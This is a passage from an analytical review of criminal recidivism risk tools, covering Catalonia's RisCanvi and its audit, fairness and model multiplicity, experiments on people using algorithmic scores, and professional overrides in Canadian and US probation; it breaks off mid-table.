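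RisCanvi makes five separate forecasts: self-harm, violence in prison, breach of the sentence (such as failing to return from leave), violent reoffending, and reoffending of any kind. Experts chose the weights for self-harm and the two kinds of violence in 2010. The other two forecasts use logistic regression with weights from 2017. The screening formula for violence in prison is short enough to give in full:

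| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Serving a sentence, not on remand | −3 |
| History of violence | 3 |
| Behaviour problems in prison | 3 |
| Drug or alcohol problems | 3 |
| Lack of money | 2 |

The cut-off for high risk is 5, and having no money counts two-thirds as much towards the score as a history of violence. In the audit's example, a sentenced prisoner with a history of violence and no money scores 2, which is low risk. The same man on remand would score 5 and reach the cut-off.

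The formula for violent reoffending, which experts wrote by hand, also uses sex and nationality. Two people with identical ratings could therefore get different scores because one was foreign, which was also the objection to the juvenile models in Catalonia.

Staff do not always complete the assessments on time. Prisoners should have one every six months, but Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that most records showed longer gaps until shortly before release. Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* reports that almost 6,000 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no risk classification. The justice department said this was partly because some had only just arrived or were on remand.

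### A learned version of RisCanvi

Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo (2021), in *Enhancing a Recidivism Prediction Tool With Machine Learning*, trained models on data from 2,027 released prisoners, 310 of whom reoffended within two years, 146 of them violently. Logistic regression did better than a neural network and a support vector machine. Its AUC was 0.76 for violent reoffending and 0.73 for any reoffending, compared with 0.72 and 0.70 for the experts' RisCanvi formula. Because there were so few violent reoffenders, each AUC for violent reoffending has a margin of error of about 0.05 either way. The model also used each prisoner's average past RisCanvi score as an input, so its improvement depended partly on the experts' formula.

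The researchers compared the methods' fairness using the average forecast each gave to people who did not reoffend, which they call the generalised false positive rate. The table gives this rate for Spanish people divided by the rate for foreigners, along with AUCs for each group. The last column covers a corrected version of the learned model.

| | RisCanvi formula | Learned model | Learned model, corrected |
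|---|---|---|---|
| Violent: AUC, Spaniards | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Violent: AUC, foreigners | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Violent: ratio of average forecasts | 1.44 | 1.64 | 1.38 |
| Any: AUC, Spaniards | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Any: AUC, foreigners | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Any: ratio of average forecasts | 1.08 | 1.30 | 1.27 |

As with the juvenile models, machine learning widened the gap in errors between Spaniards and foreigners. This time the Spaniards were worse off, because foreigners in this sample reoffended less often. But the learned model was fairer than the formula by another standard, that a score should rank people well within every group. For reoffending of any kind, the formula ranked foreigners (0.59) and people under 30 (0.58) barely better than chance, and the learned model raised these figures to 0.68 and 0.67.

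These group figures need some caution because the learned model's AUC for violence is above 0.80 for both nationalities and both age groups but only 0.76 for the whole sample. That is possible but odd, and the group figures may come from a different split of the data.

The correction is a method that Geoff Pleiss and colleagues published in 2017. It keeps each group's forecasts calibrated and narrows the gap in errors by making the tool worse for the group with the smaller errors, here the foreigners. It replaces the forecasts of random members of that group with the group's average. The AUC for violence among foreigners fell from 0.85 to 0.64, while the Spaniards' results did not change. Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo acknowledge that inequality grew on other measures, but still conclude that nobody should introduce such models without a correction. Their figures support a narrower conclusion,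 that a developer should check what a correction does to each group before using it.

### The audit and the 2026 models

RisCanvi's measured accuracy has fallen since its creators first tested it. The full version's AUC for violent reoffending was 0.80 in 2010, 0.69 in a 2017 review and 0.68 in the 2024 audit. Dribia Data Research suspects the first figure was too high because the developers tested the formula on the data they had used to build it, though patterns of reoffending may also have changed.

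The auditors recommended replacing the formulas with CatBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees. On a held-out fifth of the data, CatBoost scored 0.69 for reoffending of any kind, compared with 0.62 for the current model, and 0.73 for violent reoffending, compared with 0.71. The held-out group probably contained only about 30 violent reoffenders, so the difference for violence is very weak evidence of an improvement.

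The audit's summary says that the full version shows no serious discriminatory bias. This conclusion depends on the auditors counting a disparity as discrimination only if it disadvantaged the group they had marked for protection, such as foreigners. For reoffending of any kind, foreigners who did not reoffend were only 0.56 times as likely as Spaniards who did not reoffend to be wrongly rated high risk. At the screening stage, foreigners who did reoffend were 1.9 times as likely to be missed as Spaniards who did. Singh and Castillo cite the same audit as evidence of significant disparities between nationals and foreigners, which is also accurate.

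More than two years later, in June 2026, Singh and Castillo still describe the logistic regression as the model in use. They built alternative models using a much larger dataset. With researchers at the justice department, they turned the legal definition of reoffending into an algorithm and used it to label 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. Reoffending here means returning to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release. They trained the models on earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019, which is a harder test than a random split.

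Some of their models are simple scoring systems, with whole-number points that a person could add up by hand. None of the points can be negative, so progress on an item such as education can never raise a prisoner's score, which the current tool does not guarantee. *Algorithmic determination of recidivism outcomes for improved risk prediction*, a thesis on RisCanvi, also found that this restriction costs no accuracy. The counts below follow from the published error rates:

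| Method | Labelled high risk | Of these, reoffended | Share of reoffenders missed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | about 155 | about 85 | 84% | 55% |
| CatBoost | about 1,100 | about 480 | 12% | 71% |
| Simple scoring system | about 1,030 | about 455 | 17% | 70% |

The simple system matches CatBoost, as expected from the Washington and Florida results. Singh and Castillo conclude that this weakens the case for the auditors' more complex replacement.

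Part of the lead over RisCanvi comes from the choice of cut-off. RisCanvi labels very few people high risk, and the comparison treats "medium" as a forecast of no reoffending, the same choice that made SAVRY assessors look lenient. A tool with an AUC of 0.65, the audit's figure for the full version, could reach a balanced accuracy of about 61% with a better cut-off, if scores are normally distributed among both reoffenders and non-reoffenders. That would account for 6 points of the 15-point lead, and the rest is probably a real improvement in ranking. Adopting the simple system with its current cut-off would wrongly label over 500 more people as high risk among one year's releases.

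The largest gap in false positive rates between any two groups by age, sex or nationality was 7.5 percentage points for RisCanvi and 2.5 for the simple system. But the simple system's gap was 30 points in the training data. One year's releases include only a few dozen women, and such a large change suggests that the 2.5-point gap is partly due to chance.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

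Many models fitted to the same data can predict almost equally well yet rate the same person differently, a problem known as model multiplicity. A prisoner refused parole after a high score could fairly ask why the prison service had not used one of the models that would have rated him low.

Singh and Castillo collected 78 scoring systems with nearly the same accuracy and nearly the same gaps between groups on the training data. The systems assign widely different points to each item, but two systems gave the same label to 91% of people on average, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. Among the 2019 releases, swapping one system for another would change the label of about 170 people on average, and the labels of more than 550 depend on which of the 78 the prison service chooses.

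The models could have disagreed much more. If *r* of *K* models are wrong about someone, then *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about that person, and the total is largest when the mistakes are spread evenly across people. Suppose each of the 78 models is wrong about 35% of people. With even spreading, about 27 models would be wrong about each person and 51 would be right, so 27 × 51 = 1,377 of the 3,003 pairs would disagree, and agreement would be only 54%. The real models agree more because they mostly make the same mistakes, and they disagree mainly about people close to the cut-off. Singh and Castillo suggest that their restrictions on the points and on group gaps also narrowed the range of models. Earlier work on the COMPAS data found more disagreement.

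The 91% also leaves out most of the choices developers make, because all 78 systems use the same 43 ratings, definition of reoffending and training records. In *Forks Over Knives*, Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020) call the wider problem "predictive inconsistency", in which equally defensible choices about data, outcomes and categories give one person different scores. In the Iowa Supreme Court case *State v. Gordon*, one tool rated a man high risk for sexual reoffending and another rated him average. Software can also implement developers' choices incorrectly. The RisCanvi auditors found that the code used a cut-off of 0.97 for breach of sentence at the screening stage, instead of the documented 3.20.

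Human assessors disagree too, and probably more often. The correlations between SAVRY assessors' summary ratings imply that, if they had to divide people into a riskier and a safer half, they would agree on about 73% of people in Catalonia and 84% in Singapore. But the comparison favours the models, because they all start from the same ratings. If two officials rated a prisoner separately and then applied different models, the result would depend on differences between the officials as well as between the models. Replacing the final judgement with a formula therefore removes only part of the arbitrariness.

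Greene and colleagues point out that when judges disagree, one of them may have noticed a relevant detail that the others overlooked. That cannot explain a disagreement between two models with identical inputs. However, once a model is chosen, it makes the same questionable judgement about similar people every time, while a prisoner assessed by several people over the years has some chance that their quirks will cancel out.

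Singh and Castillo propose to resolve doubt in the prisoner's favour by giving each person the lowest score from any of the 78 systems. On the 2019 releases, this cut the false positive rate from 43% for the single scoring system to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Balanced accuracy was about the same, at 71%. The policy probably did well partly because the training data contained too many reoffenders. For the most recent years, researchers could already identify people who had returned to prison, but could not yet confirm who had stayed out for five years. The models therefore tended to overestimate risk, and choosing the lowest score offset this. Where a high score leads to a place on a treatment programme, however, using the lowest score could deny help to people about whom the models disagree.

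## Laboratory experiments with and without an algorithm

The studies discussed so far compared formulas with ratings that professionals had made in the course of other work. In an experiment, researchers control what people see. They summarise the files of defendants whose later records they know, using a few lines of text for each, and ask participants how likely each person is to be rearrested. Some participants see only the summary. Others also see an algorithm's score, either beside the summary or after a first forecast, which they may then revise. Researchers choose at random who sees the score, so they can attribute a clear difference between the groups to it.

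In this format, Daniel's file would be cut to a sentence or two describing a 15-year-old male charged with robbery, with two earlier findings of guilt. It would leave out the classmate's broken nose, the uncle and the football. Nearly all the experiments concern the judgement of overall risk. Participants do not rate individual items, and no real case depends on their answers.

### People against algorithms

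The best-known experiment is Julia Dressel and Hany Farid's *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each of them 50 descriptions of defendants from the Broward County data, listing sex, age, current charge and number of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, and learned after each answer whether they were right. They were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS. The similar accuracy of people recruited online raised doubts about whether courts should pay for a commercial tool.

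Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that this set-up had inflated people's accuracy. Participants saw only the most predictive facts, received feedback after every answer, and judged a group in which almost half reoffended. The researchers varied all three conditions with 645 participants, who made 32,250 forecasts. Under the original conditions they replicated the original result, with accuracy of 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a logistic regression. Without feedback, people were still 62% accurate.

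Only 11% of the same defendants were rearrested for a violent crime. COMPAS and the regression both predicted this outcome with 89% accuracy. People were 83% accurate with feedback and 60% accurate without it, although the instructions repeatedly included the base rate. At 60% accuracy, 40 forecasts in 100 were wrong. At most 11 of these could be missed rearrests, so at least 29 were false alarms, which means participants predicted a violent rearrest for at least 32% of the defendants who had none.

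This gap is less impressive than it looks, because a tool that labelled nobody violent would also be right 89% of the time. Participants misjudged how common violence is, and feedback partly corrected this, but they may still have been able to tell riskier people from safer ones. Better evidence on this comes from two groups of offenders with LSI-R scores. Some participants saw a short description of each person, and others saw a richer one with a sentence on each of ten LSI-R factors, such as drinking or work. Lin and colleagues then ranked the offenders by forecast risk and calculated what share of the actual reoffenders were in the riskier half. Guessing would put 50% there.

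| Ranked by, using the richer description | First group (29% reoffended) | Second group (9% reoffended) |
|---|---|---|
| People, without feedback | 57% | 58% |
| LSI-R score | 62% | 74% |
| Logistic regression | 66% | 80% |

With the short descriptions, people ranked offenders about as well as the regression did. The extra facts improved the regression's ranking but barely changed the people's.

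In the richer condition, participants weighed a fixed list of rated factors without a formula, which is the closest these experiments come to structured professional judgement. They did worse than the plain score. Trained assessors did better in Chevalier's pooled results, where their summary ratings did as well as total scores on average and added some predictive value to them. Training could explain the difference, as could the extra information real assessors get from reading the file or meeting the person.

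Dressel and Farid's result also has a weakness unrelated to feedback. Their comparison of AUCs pooled many participants' answers for each defendant, whereas a defendant normally faces one judge. A crowd's average forecast is often better than a typical member's.

### People with a score in front of them

Courts use scores as advice, so it is more practical to ask whether advice improves people's forecasts. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 Mechanical Turk workers to estimate, in steps of 10%, the probability that defendants released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date. Each worker judged 25 defendants, and about half of the workers also saw the forecast of a machine-learning model with an AUC of 0.67.

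The reward for each forecast was 1 − (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. The reward was 1 for a forecast of 0% when the defendant kept to the terms, and 0.75 for a forecast of 50% whatever the outcome.

| Who made the forecast | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
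| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Showing people the score closed about three-fifths of the gap in reward between them and the model, and about two-fifths of the gap in false positives. Only 24% of the people who saw the score did better than it. Among the participants who described their strategy, the ten who copied the score earned the most.

Green and Chen's second experiment that year, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested several ways of presenting the score to 1,156 people. Performance was 0.750 for people alone and 0.803 for the model alone. Showing people the score beside the description gave 0.774. The best presentation, at 0.782, had people make their own forecast first and revise it after seeing the score. Explaining which facts had raised or lowered the score did not significantly improve performance over showing the score alone.

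These gains look smaller when compared with giving the same forecast for every defendant. In the sample, 32.3% of defendants broke the terms of their release, so a participant who always answered "30%" would have expected to earn 0.781, which only the best arrangement matched. Much of the benefit of the algorithm's score may therefore have come from stopping people from making extreme forecasts, and that would not help a judge decide which of two defendants is more dangerous.

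The same point explains why feedback helped Lin's participants and hurt Green and Chen's, whose average fell to 0.751, about the level of people who saw no risk score. Participants learned from feedback only whether a person had offended, and many responded by moving their forecasts to 0% or 100%. If a defendant's true chance of offending is 30%, a forecast of 30% scores 0.79 on average and a forecast of 0% scores 0.70. Lin and colleagues counted whether a forecast fell on the right side of 50%, so the two forecasts are equally good by their measure.

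Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, found that advice had much less effect. Their 103 participants, most of whom had served on a jury, made yes-or-no forecasts for 50 Broward defendants, saw the forecasts of a program that was right 68% of the time, and answered again. They changed 390 of 5,150 answers (7.6%), and their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%.

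Counts from the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that participants followed advice slightly more readily when it predicted reoffending, once one allows for how often they had initially disagreed with the program. When the program predicted reoffending, participants had disagreed 309 times, and the advice reduced this by a net 80, or 26%. When it predicted no reoffending, they had disagreed 1,149 times, and the advice reduced this by a net 210, or 18%. The paper concludes that people follow advice more readily when it predicts no reoffending, because twice as many changes went in that direction. However, participants had initially predicted reoffending far more often than the program did, so most of the advice they could accept predicted no reoffending.

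Green and Chen's participants, by contrast, made forecasts about 60% of the way from what people forecast unaided to the score. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) largely explains the discrepancy. Its 531 participants gave both a probability and a yes-or-no forecast of rearrest for offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania. Seeing the score changed the probabilities substantially but rarely changed the yes-or-no answers. For example, a participant who lowers a forecast from 80% to 60% after seeing a score of 40% has moved halfway towards the score but still expects a rearrest.

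People often predicted that an offender would be rearrested even when they had put the chance well below 50%. Their probability estimates averaged 50%, but they predicted rearrest for 59% of offenders. The actual rearrest rate was 42%, and the model, using a 50% cut-off, predicted rearrest for 30%. A study that infers people's yes-or-no predictions from their probability estimates will therefore get their false positive rate wrong.

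Researchers also disagree about whether to show the score first. Psychologists expect people who see a number first to anchor on it and give answers closer to it. Fogliato and colleagues found no such effect. Participants who committed to a forecast before seeing the score ended up closer to it than those who saw it first, and the two groups were almost equally accurate.

### Whether advice widens group differences

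Green and Chen's participants saw each defendant's race, which the model did not use, and they responded differently to the same scores for Black and white defendants. When the score was lower than the forecasts of people who did not see it, participants moved about 60% of the way towards it for both groups. When it was higher, they moved 68% of the way for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants, which raised their forecasts by an average of 7.5 and 6.3 percentage points respectively. Green and Chen call this pattern "disparate interactions" and report that the score's influence was 25.9% greater for Black defendants. That is a fair description of the ratio, but the difference between the average increases was only 1.2 percentage points.

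Participants' departures from the score are clearer evidence. They went above it in 30% of forecasts about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants, and below it in 29% and 37% respectively. On average, their forecasts were 2.4 points above the score for Black defendants and 0.2 points below it for white defendants, so their discretion widened the gap in forecast risk by 2.6 points. Once Green and Chen accounted for the defendants' other characteristics, race had no significant link with these departures. Participants had reacted to earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which were more common among the Black defendants and which the score had already counted. A probation officer may also count a record twice, by seeing a high score and then treating the long record that produced it as a further reason for concern.

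The timing of the score made a large difference. In the second experiment, participants who saw the score from the start departed from it in a way that widened the racial gap by 2.3 points, compared with 0.6 points for those who made their own forecast first.

Fogliato and colleagues could not reproduce the racial effect, perhaps for two reasons. Their model used race as an input, because models without it overestimated white offenders' risk relative to Black offenders', so participants had less reason to adjust for race themselves. They also accepted a result only if chance would produce it less than one time in 1,000. Green and Chen's first finding about upward shifts, which chance would produce 2 times in 100, would have failed that test, though some results from their second experiment would have passed. The racial effect probably exists in some settings and is small, but nobody has shown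 that it occurs among officials as well as crowd workers.

*Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2020), by Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan, found a larger effect, this time on the decision itself. Several hundred US judges read a description of a case and said what sentence they would pass. The defendant was either relatively poor or relatively well off, and some of the judges also saw a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to imprison the richer defendant and more likely to imprison the poorer one, though the information about risk was the same. A plausible reason is that judges thinking about blame may treat a hard life as grounds for mercy, while judges prompted by the assessment to think about risk may treat it as a sign of future offending. If so, a risk score can widen the gap in sentencing between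 two groups even when both receive the same score.

### Professionals who work with RisCanvi

Most of these experiments relied on crowd workers. For *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) also recruited professionals through the Catalan justice department, including people who use RisCanvi, the prison instrument described in the previous section. Their 609 participants were 541 crowd workers living in Catalonia, spread over three rounds, and 68 people with relevant training.

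All participants forecast the risk of the same 11 prisoners, three of whom had reoffended. The researchers had built the cases by mixing the details of similar real prisoners, so that no description matched a real person. Participants first practised on three cases and learned the outcomes. For each of the 11, they saw the ratings on 23 RisCanvi items and made a forecast. Those outside the control group then saw the forecast of a logistic regression trained on the same items, and could revise their own. They saw the model's forecast either as a probability from 0 to 100% or as a score from 0 to 10 that showed the prisoner's risk relative to other prisoners. The table gives the AUC of the participants' forecasts before and after they saw the model's.

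| Participants | Number | Control group | Probability scale | Relative scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, round 1 | 247 | 0.60 | 0.58 → 0.61 | |
| Crowd, round 2 | 146 | 0.65 | 0.58 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.62 |
| Crowd, round 3 | 148 | 0.65 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.66 |
| Data science students | 14 | | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| Data science professionals | 11 | | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.72 |
| Criminology students | 4 | | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
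| Professionals, first group | 25 | | 0.64 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| Professionals, second group | 14 | | 0.55 → 0.70 | 0.56 → 0.59 |

Another 100 people in round 1 saw the model's forecast only as a category, such as "high", and their AUC went from 0.60 to 0.62. The model's AUC on the cases was 0.61 in round 1. The researchers then replaced two cases, which raised the model's AUC to 0.75, close to its accuracy on real prisoners.

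Portela and colleagues conclude that participants with relevant training outperformed the crowd, but the professionals did so only after seeing the model's forecast. Before that, the first group of professionals scored 0.64 and the second about 0.55, no better than crowd workers in the control groups. The data scientists and four criminology students were already ahead of the crowd. After seeing the model's forecast, participants with a background in criminology or prison work changed 37% of their own forecasts, compared with 26% for the crowd and 13% for the data scientists. On the probability scale, the first group of professionals ended up about as accurate as the model.

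The gains are probably smaller than the table suggests. In round 2, crowd workers who expected to see a forecast started at 0.58, while the control group reached 0.65 on the same task. Portela and colleagues suggest that people made less effort when they knew help was coming. On the probability scale, accuracy was 0.67 with the advice and 0.65 in the control group, and few such differences were statistically significant. The professionals had no control group, so their rise from 0.64 to 0.77 may be overstated for the same reason. With three reoffenders and eight others, there are also only 24 pairs of cases to rank, so getting one more pair right raises a participant's AUC by 0.04. Eleven cases are too few to compare errors between Spanish and foreign prisoners.

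The wording of the question also caused some confusion, because early participants forecast arrest for any new crime while the model forecast violent reoffending. Portela and colleagues corrected the wording for the third round of crowd workers and the second group of professionals, and saw no substantial change.

Afterwards, 13 of the trained participants (three data scientists, four criminology students and six justice department staff, most of them psychologists) discussed the task in focus groups. The staff objected that items with three possible answers do not capture a prisoner's situation. They said this is why they sometimes "compensate" in real assessments, offsetting a high rating on one item with a low rating on another so that the final score matches what they think appropriate for the person. One added that some colleagues rate more punitively and others more protectively.

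This matters more for comparing formulas with judgement than any of the accuracy figures do. An assessor who adjusts the items until the formula gives the answer they wanted has overridden it, yet the justice department's records would show that the assessor and the formula agreed. Six people are too few to show how common the practice is, but a low rate of recorded overrides does not rule it out.

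The staff regarded a 30% risk as high and a reason for concern, whereas some data scientists did not think even 50% was high. When the model disagreed with them, data scientists tended to move halfway towards it, while the staff kept their own forecast if they felt sure of it. Some of the staff believed they were using the real RisCanvi, although the instructions said otherwise, so their habits with that tool may have affected how much they trusted the study's model. The psychologists worried that a judge might set aside their report in favour of the score. None of the participants who worked in the prison system wanted a fully automatic assessment, but participants saw uses for the model in training new staff and checking difficult cases.

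### Trusting the score at the right time

People can rely on a score too much, copying its mistakes, or too little, ignoring it when it is right. Advice works best for people who can tell when it is right, and Green and Chen's participants could not. In the first experiment, the more confident participants were, the worse they did, and their opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the cases they saw. In the second, three of the five ways of presenting the pretrial score led people to rely on it less when it was closer to the truth.

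Grgić-Hlača and colleagues paid some participants for correct answers and gave others immediate feedback, but neither group followed the program's advice more often. Participants did so only when they were paid to agree with the program. With a heavy penalty for wrongly rejecting its advice, accuracy reached 64.5%, still below the program's 68%. Each of these groups had only 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from feedback.

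*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested an automated policy that showed the score only when it was likely to help. In an experiment with 1,096 crowd workers who each judged 50 defendants, this policy improved forecasts more than showing the score every time.

Courts have relied on warnings instead. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required any report containing a COMPAS score to carry a written notice of the tool's limits, including that the company keeps its method secret and that some studies have questioned whether the scores rate minority offenders as too risky. The court also expected judges to use their own discretion about each defendant. Green and Chen object that this assumes judges can spot bad forecasts, which their participants could not do.

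Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the notice in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021), with 878 lay people who had jury experience and 50 past cases. The warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail, and participants got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Neither plainer language nor a statement of how often the program was wrong helped. Striking graphic warnings, combined with feedback and payment for correct answers, made people follow the advice less, but mostly where it was closer to the truth. A general warning gives readers reason to doubt every score equally, without helping them identify the inaccurate ones.

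### What short descriptions leave out

Most of these experiments could not have shown how well discretion can work. The strongest argument for letting people override a formula is that they may know a decisive fact that the formula leaves out, known as a "broken leg". Apart from race and gender, Green and Chen's participants had no information about a defendant that the model lacked. Portela's professionals saw ratings that the model had also used, and complained that they could not examine what the ratings were based on. The experiments therefore nearly eliminate what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call *U*, the useful facts missing from the data. People without extra information can at best match a well-fitted model, so the participants were almost certain not to beat it.

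The descriptions also leave out most of the distracting information in real cases. Lin and colleagues point out that real files contain lawyers' arguments, victims' statements and contradictory reports, and that judges see how a defendant behaves in court. This information might mislead judges more than it informs them. An experiment that removes both the useful facts and the distractions cannot show which matter more, so it could understate or overstate how well officials do.

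Participants also work very quickly. Those in Fogliato's study spent a median of 10 seconds on each offender, and around 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the survey failed an attention test and had to leave. A SAVRY assessor, by contrast, interviews the young person and someone who knows the case, and has had training in the tool and perhaps years of practice with it. Even short exposure to a score changes people's own forecasts. In Portela's study, participants' first forecasts moved closer to the model's as they worked through 11 cases, and Green and Chen's participants made better first forecasts after seeing the score on earlier cases. Years of use might make officials better forecasters even without the score, or might only teach them to predict what the score will be.

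Participants in these experiments have only a few dollars at stake, whereas an official's mistake can deprive someone of their liberty or lead to an injury. The payments in Grgić-Hlača's study suggest how pressure might affect predictions. The false positive rate was 30% when participants were penalised more for wrongly predicting a crime and 49% when they were penalised more for missing one. Accuracy was slightly lower in the second group, and both groups saw the same program's advice. A judge who fears bad publicity over a released defendant is under the second kind of pressure, but experiments with crowd workers cannot measure how strong it is.

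Finally, judges do more than forecast. Fogliato and colleagues examined real sentences in Pennsylvania and found that the decision to imprison depended on the seriousness of the offence as well as the chance of rearrest. Skeem's experiment did ask judges for a sentence, but for a hypothetical defendant. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) notes that earlier research on how scores affect judges used either hypothetical cases or observational data from the courts.

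## Records of professionals overriding a tool

Probation and prison services that score people with a formula usually let staff change the resulting risk level. The file then contains both levels, so researchers can compare each with what the person later did. Unlike most participants in experiments, the staff who make these changes have training and experience, and have often met the person. Here they are judging overall risk, although the same officer may also have rated the individual items in the formula.

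### How an override differs from a SAVRY rating

In SAVRY, the assessor's judgement is the last step of the method. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) describes an override as one way to add clinical information to a result that a formula has already produced. If Daniel's assessor gives him a summary rating of high, that is not an override, because his 17 points have no level attached. The invented points formula did give him a level, so an officer who thought "moderate" was more accurate would have to change it and, in many agencies, give a reason.

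Orton and colleagues give two examples of a justified override. An officer might raise the risk level of someone whose offending has a cause the tool leaves out, or lower the level of a woman who scores high but is physically incapacitated. The second is what Meehl called a "broken leg" case.

Every completed SAVRY assessment ends in a professional judgement, so studies of its summary ratings cover easy cases as well as hard ones. An override happens only when someone disagrees with the formula or agency policy singles out a type of case. Research on overrides therefore tests professional judgement mostly where it conflicts with a score.

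### Accuracy before and after

Much of this research comes from Canada and uses the Level of Service family of instruments, which includes the LSI-R and the YLS/CMI. In Ontario, *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) compared people convicted of sexual offences with other offenders, and Orton and colleagues later examined a larger group. CIRICS, a Quebec research centre, publishes summaries of two studies from the province, one of adults (Guay and Parent, 2018) and one of young people (Parent and colleagues). The largest study, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), covered almost 260,000 people in the US federal probation system. It also summarises earlier work, including a 2016 study of Canadian youths by Schmidt and colleagues.

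| Group | People | Levels changed | Direction | Accuracy after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal supervision | 259,571 | 10.6% | 99% up | Lower |
| Ontario adults | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94% up | Generally lower |
| Ontario adults convicted of sexual offences | 1,905 | 35.1% | Mostly up | Lower |
| Quebec adults | 3,646 | 6.5% | 61% down | Lower |
| Quebec youths | 597 | 32.5% | 93% up | No better |
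| Canadian youths, sexual offences | 204 | 74.0% | All up | Lower |
| Canadian youths, other offences | 184 | 41.6% | All up | Lower |

McCafferty's 2015 study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, which Cohen and colleagues also describe, found a milder result. Staff changed 7% of the tool's risk levels, and the fall in accuracy could be due to chance. Override rates varied between counties, so a young person's final level depended partly on where the case was heard. Tool developers advise agencies to keep overrides below 10% of assessments, and some suggest 2% or 3%. Most of the groups in the table exceed 10%.

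None of these studies found that overrides improved the prediction of reoffending in general. *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014), the master's thesis behind the Orton paper, compared risk levels before and after overrides by type of offence. For people convicted of violent or sexual offences, the original levels were significantly better at predicting general, violent and non-violent reoffending. The final levels were slightly but not significantly better at predicting sexual reoffending, the only hint of a benefit from overrides. For people convicted of non-violent offences, overrides made no significant difference.

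When staff raise the risk level of a man convicted of rape, they may have in mind a rare but serious outcome, another sexual offence. In Wormith and colleagues' sample, 44.1% of the people convicted of sexual offences reoffended in some way, but only 3.7% committed another recorded sexual offence. If staff raise a level because of the risk of sexual reoffending, the change will look like a mistake when researchers test it against reoffending of any kind. This does not fully excuse the overrides, because the unadjusted score already predicted sexual reoffending with an AUC of 0.74. Wormith and colleagues also found that staff had based their changes partly on characteristics unrelated to risk.

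### What US federal officers changed

Cohen and colleagues give enough detail to separate several kinds of override. Federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which scores people from 0 to 18 on 15 factors. Scores of 0 to 5 are low risk, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate and 13 or more high. The risk level determines how closely an officer supervises the person. Cohen and colleagues followed everyone for two years and counted new arrests, excluding those for breaking supervision rules.

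Federal policy listed four groups as suitable for an override: people convicted of sexual offences, persistently violent people, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long records. Officers could also override for any other reason if they wrote a justification. A supervisor had to approve every change. The table shows how well the risk levels ranked people who received an override, before and after officers changed the levels.

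| Type of override | People | AUC, original level | AUC, final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sexual offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Most of the loss of accuracy came from the policy on sexual offences, and individual officers contributed little. Officers applied the policy to more than four in five of the people whose current conviction was for a sexual offence, and it put 93% of the people it covered in the high category. The policy used the type of offence to predict reoffending. With nearly everyone in one category, it could hardly rank them by risk, so the AUC was about 0.5. Federal policy has since changed to require a full background investigation before officers set the level.

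These AUCs cover only the tenth of people whose levels changed, so they exaggerate the overall effect. If Cohen and colleagues' comparison group is typical of everyone whose level stayed the same, the AUC for the full caseload fell from about 0.69 to about 0.67. But overrides moved about 17,000 people into the high category, which had held about 22,000, so more than two in five of the people under the closest supervision were there because of an override. Police arrested 17% of those 17,000 within two years.

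### Did officers know something the formula did not?

An officer who raises a level is predicting that the person is more dangerous than others with the same score. Cohen and colleagues tested this by matching 94% of the people who had discretionary overrides to people whose levels were unchanged. The pairs were alike in age, sex, ethnicity, court district and scores on each part of the PCRA. The right-hand column below is calculated from their published odds, and gives ranges because those odds were rounded.

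| Original level | Rearrested, with a discretionary override | Rearrested, similar people with no override |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% | 6–7% |
| Low/moderate | 20.6% | 16–18% |
| Moderate | 29.3% | 25–28% |

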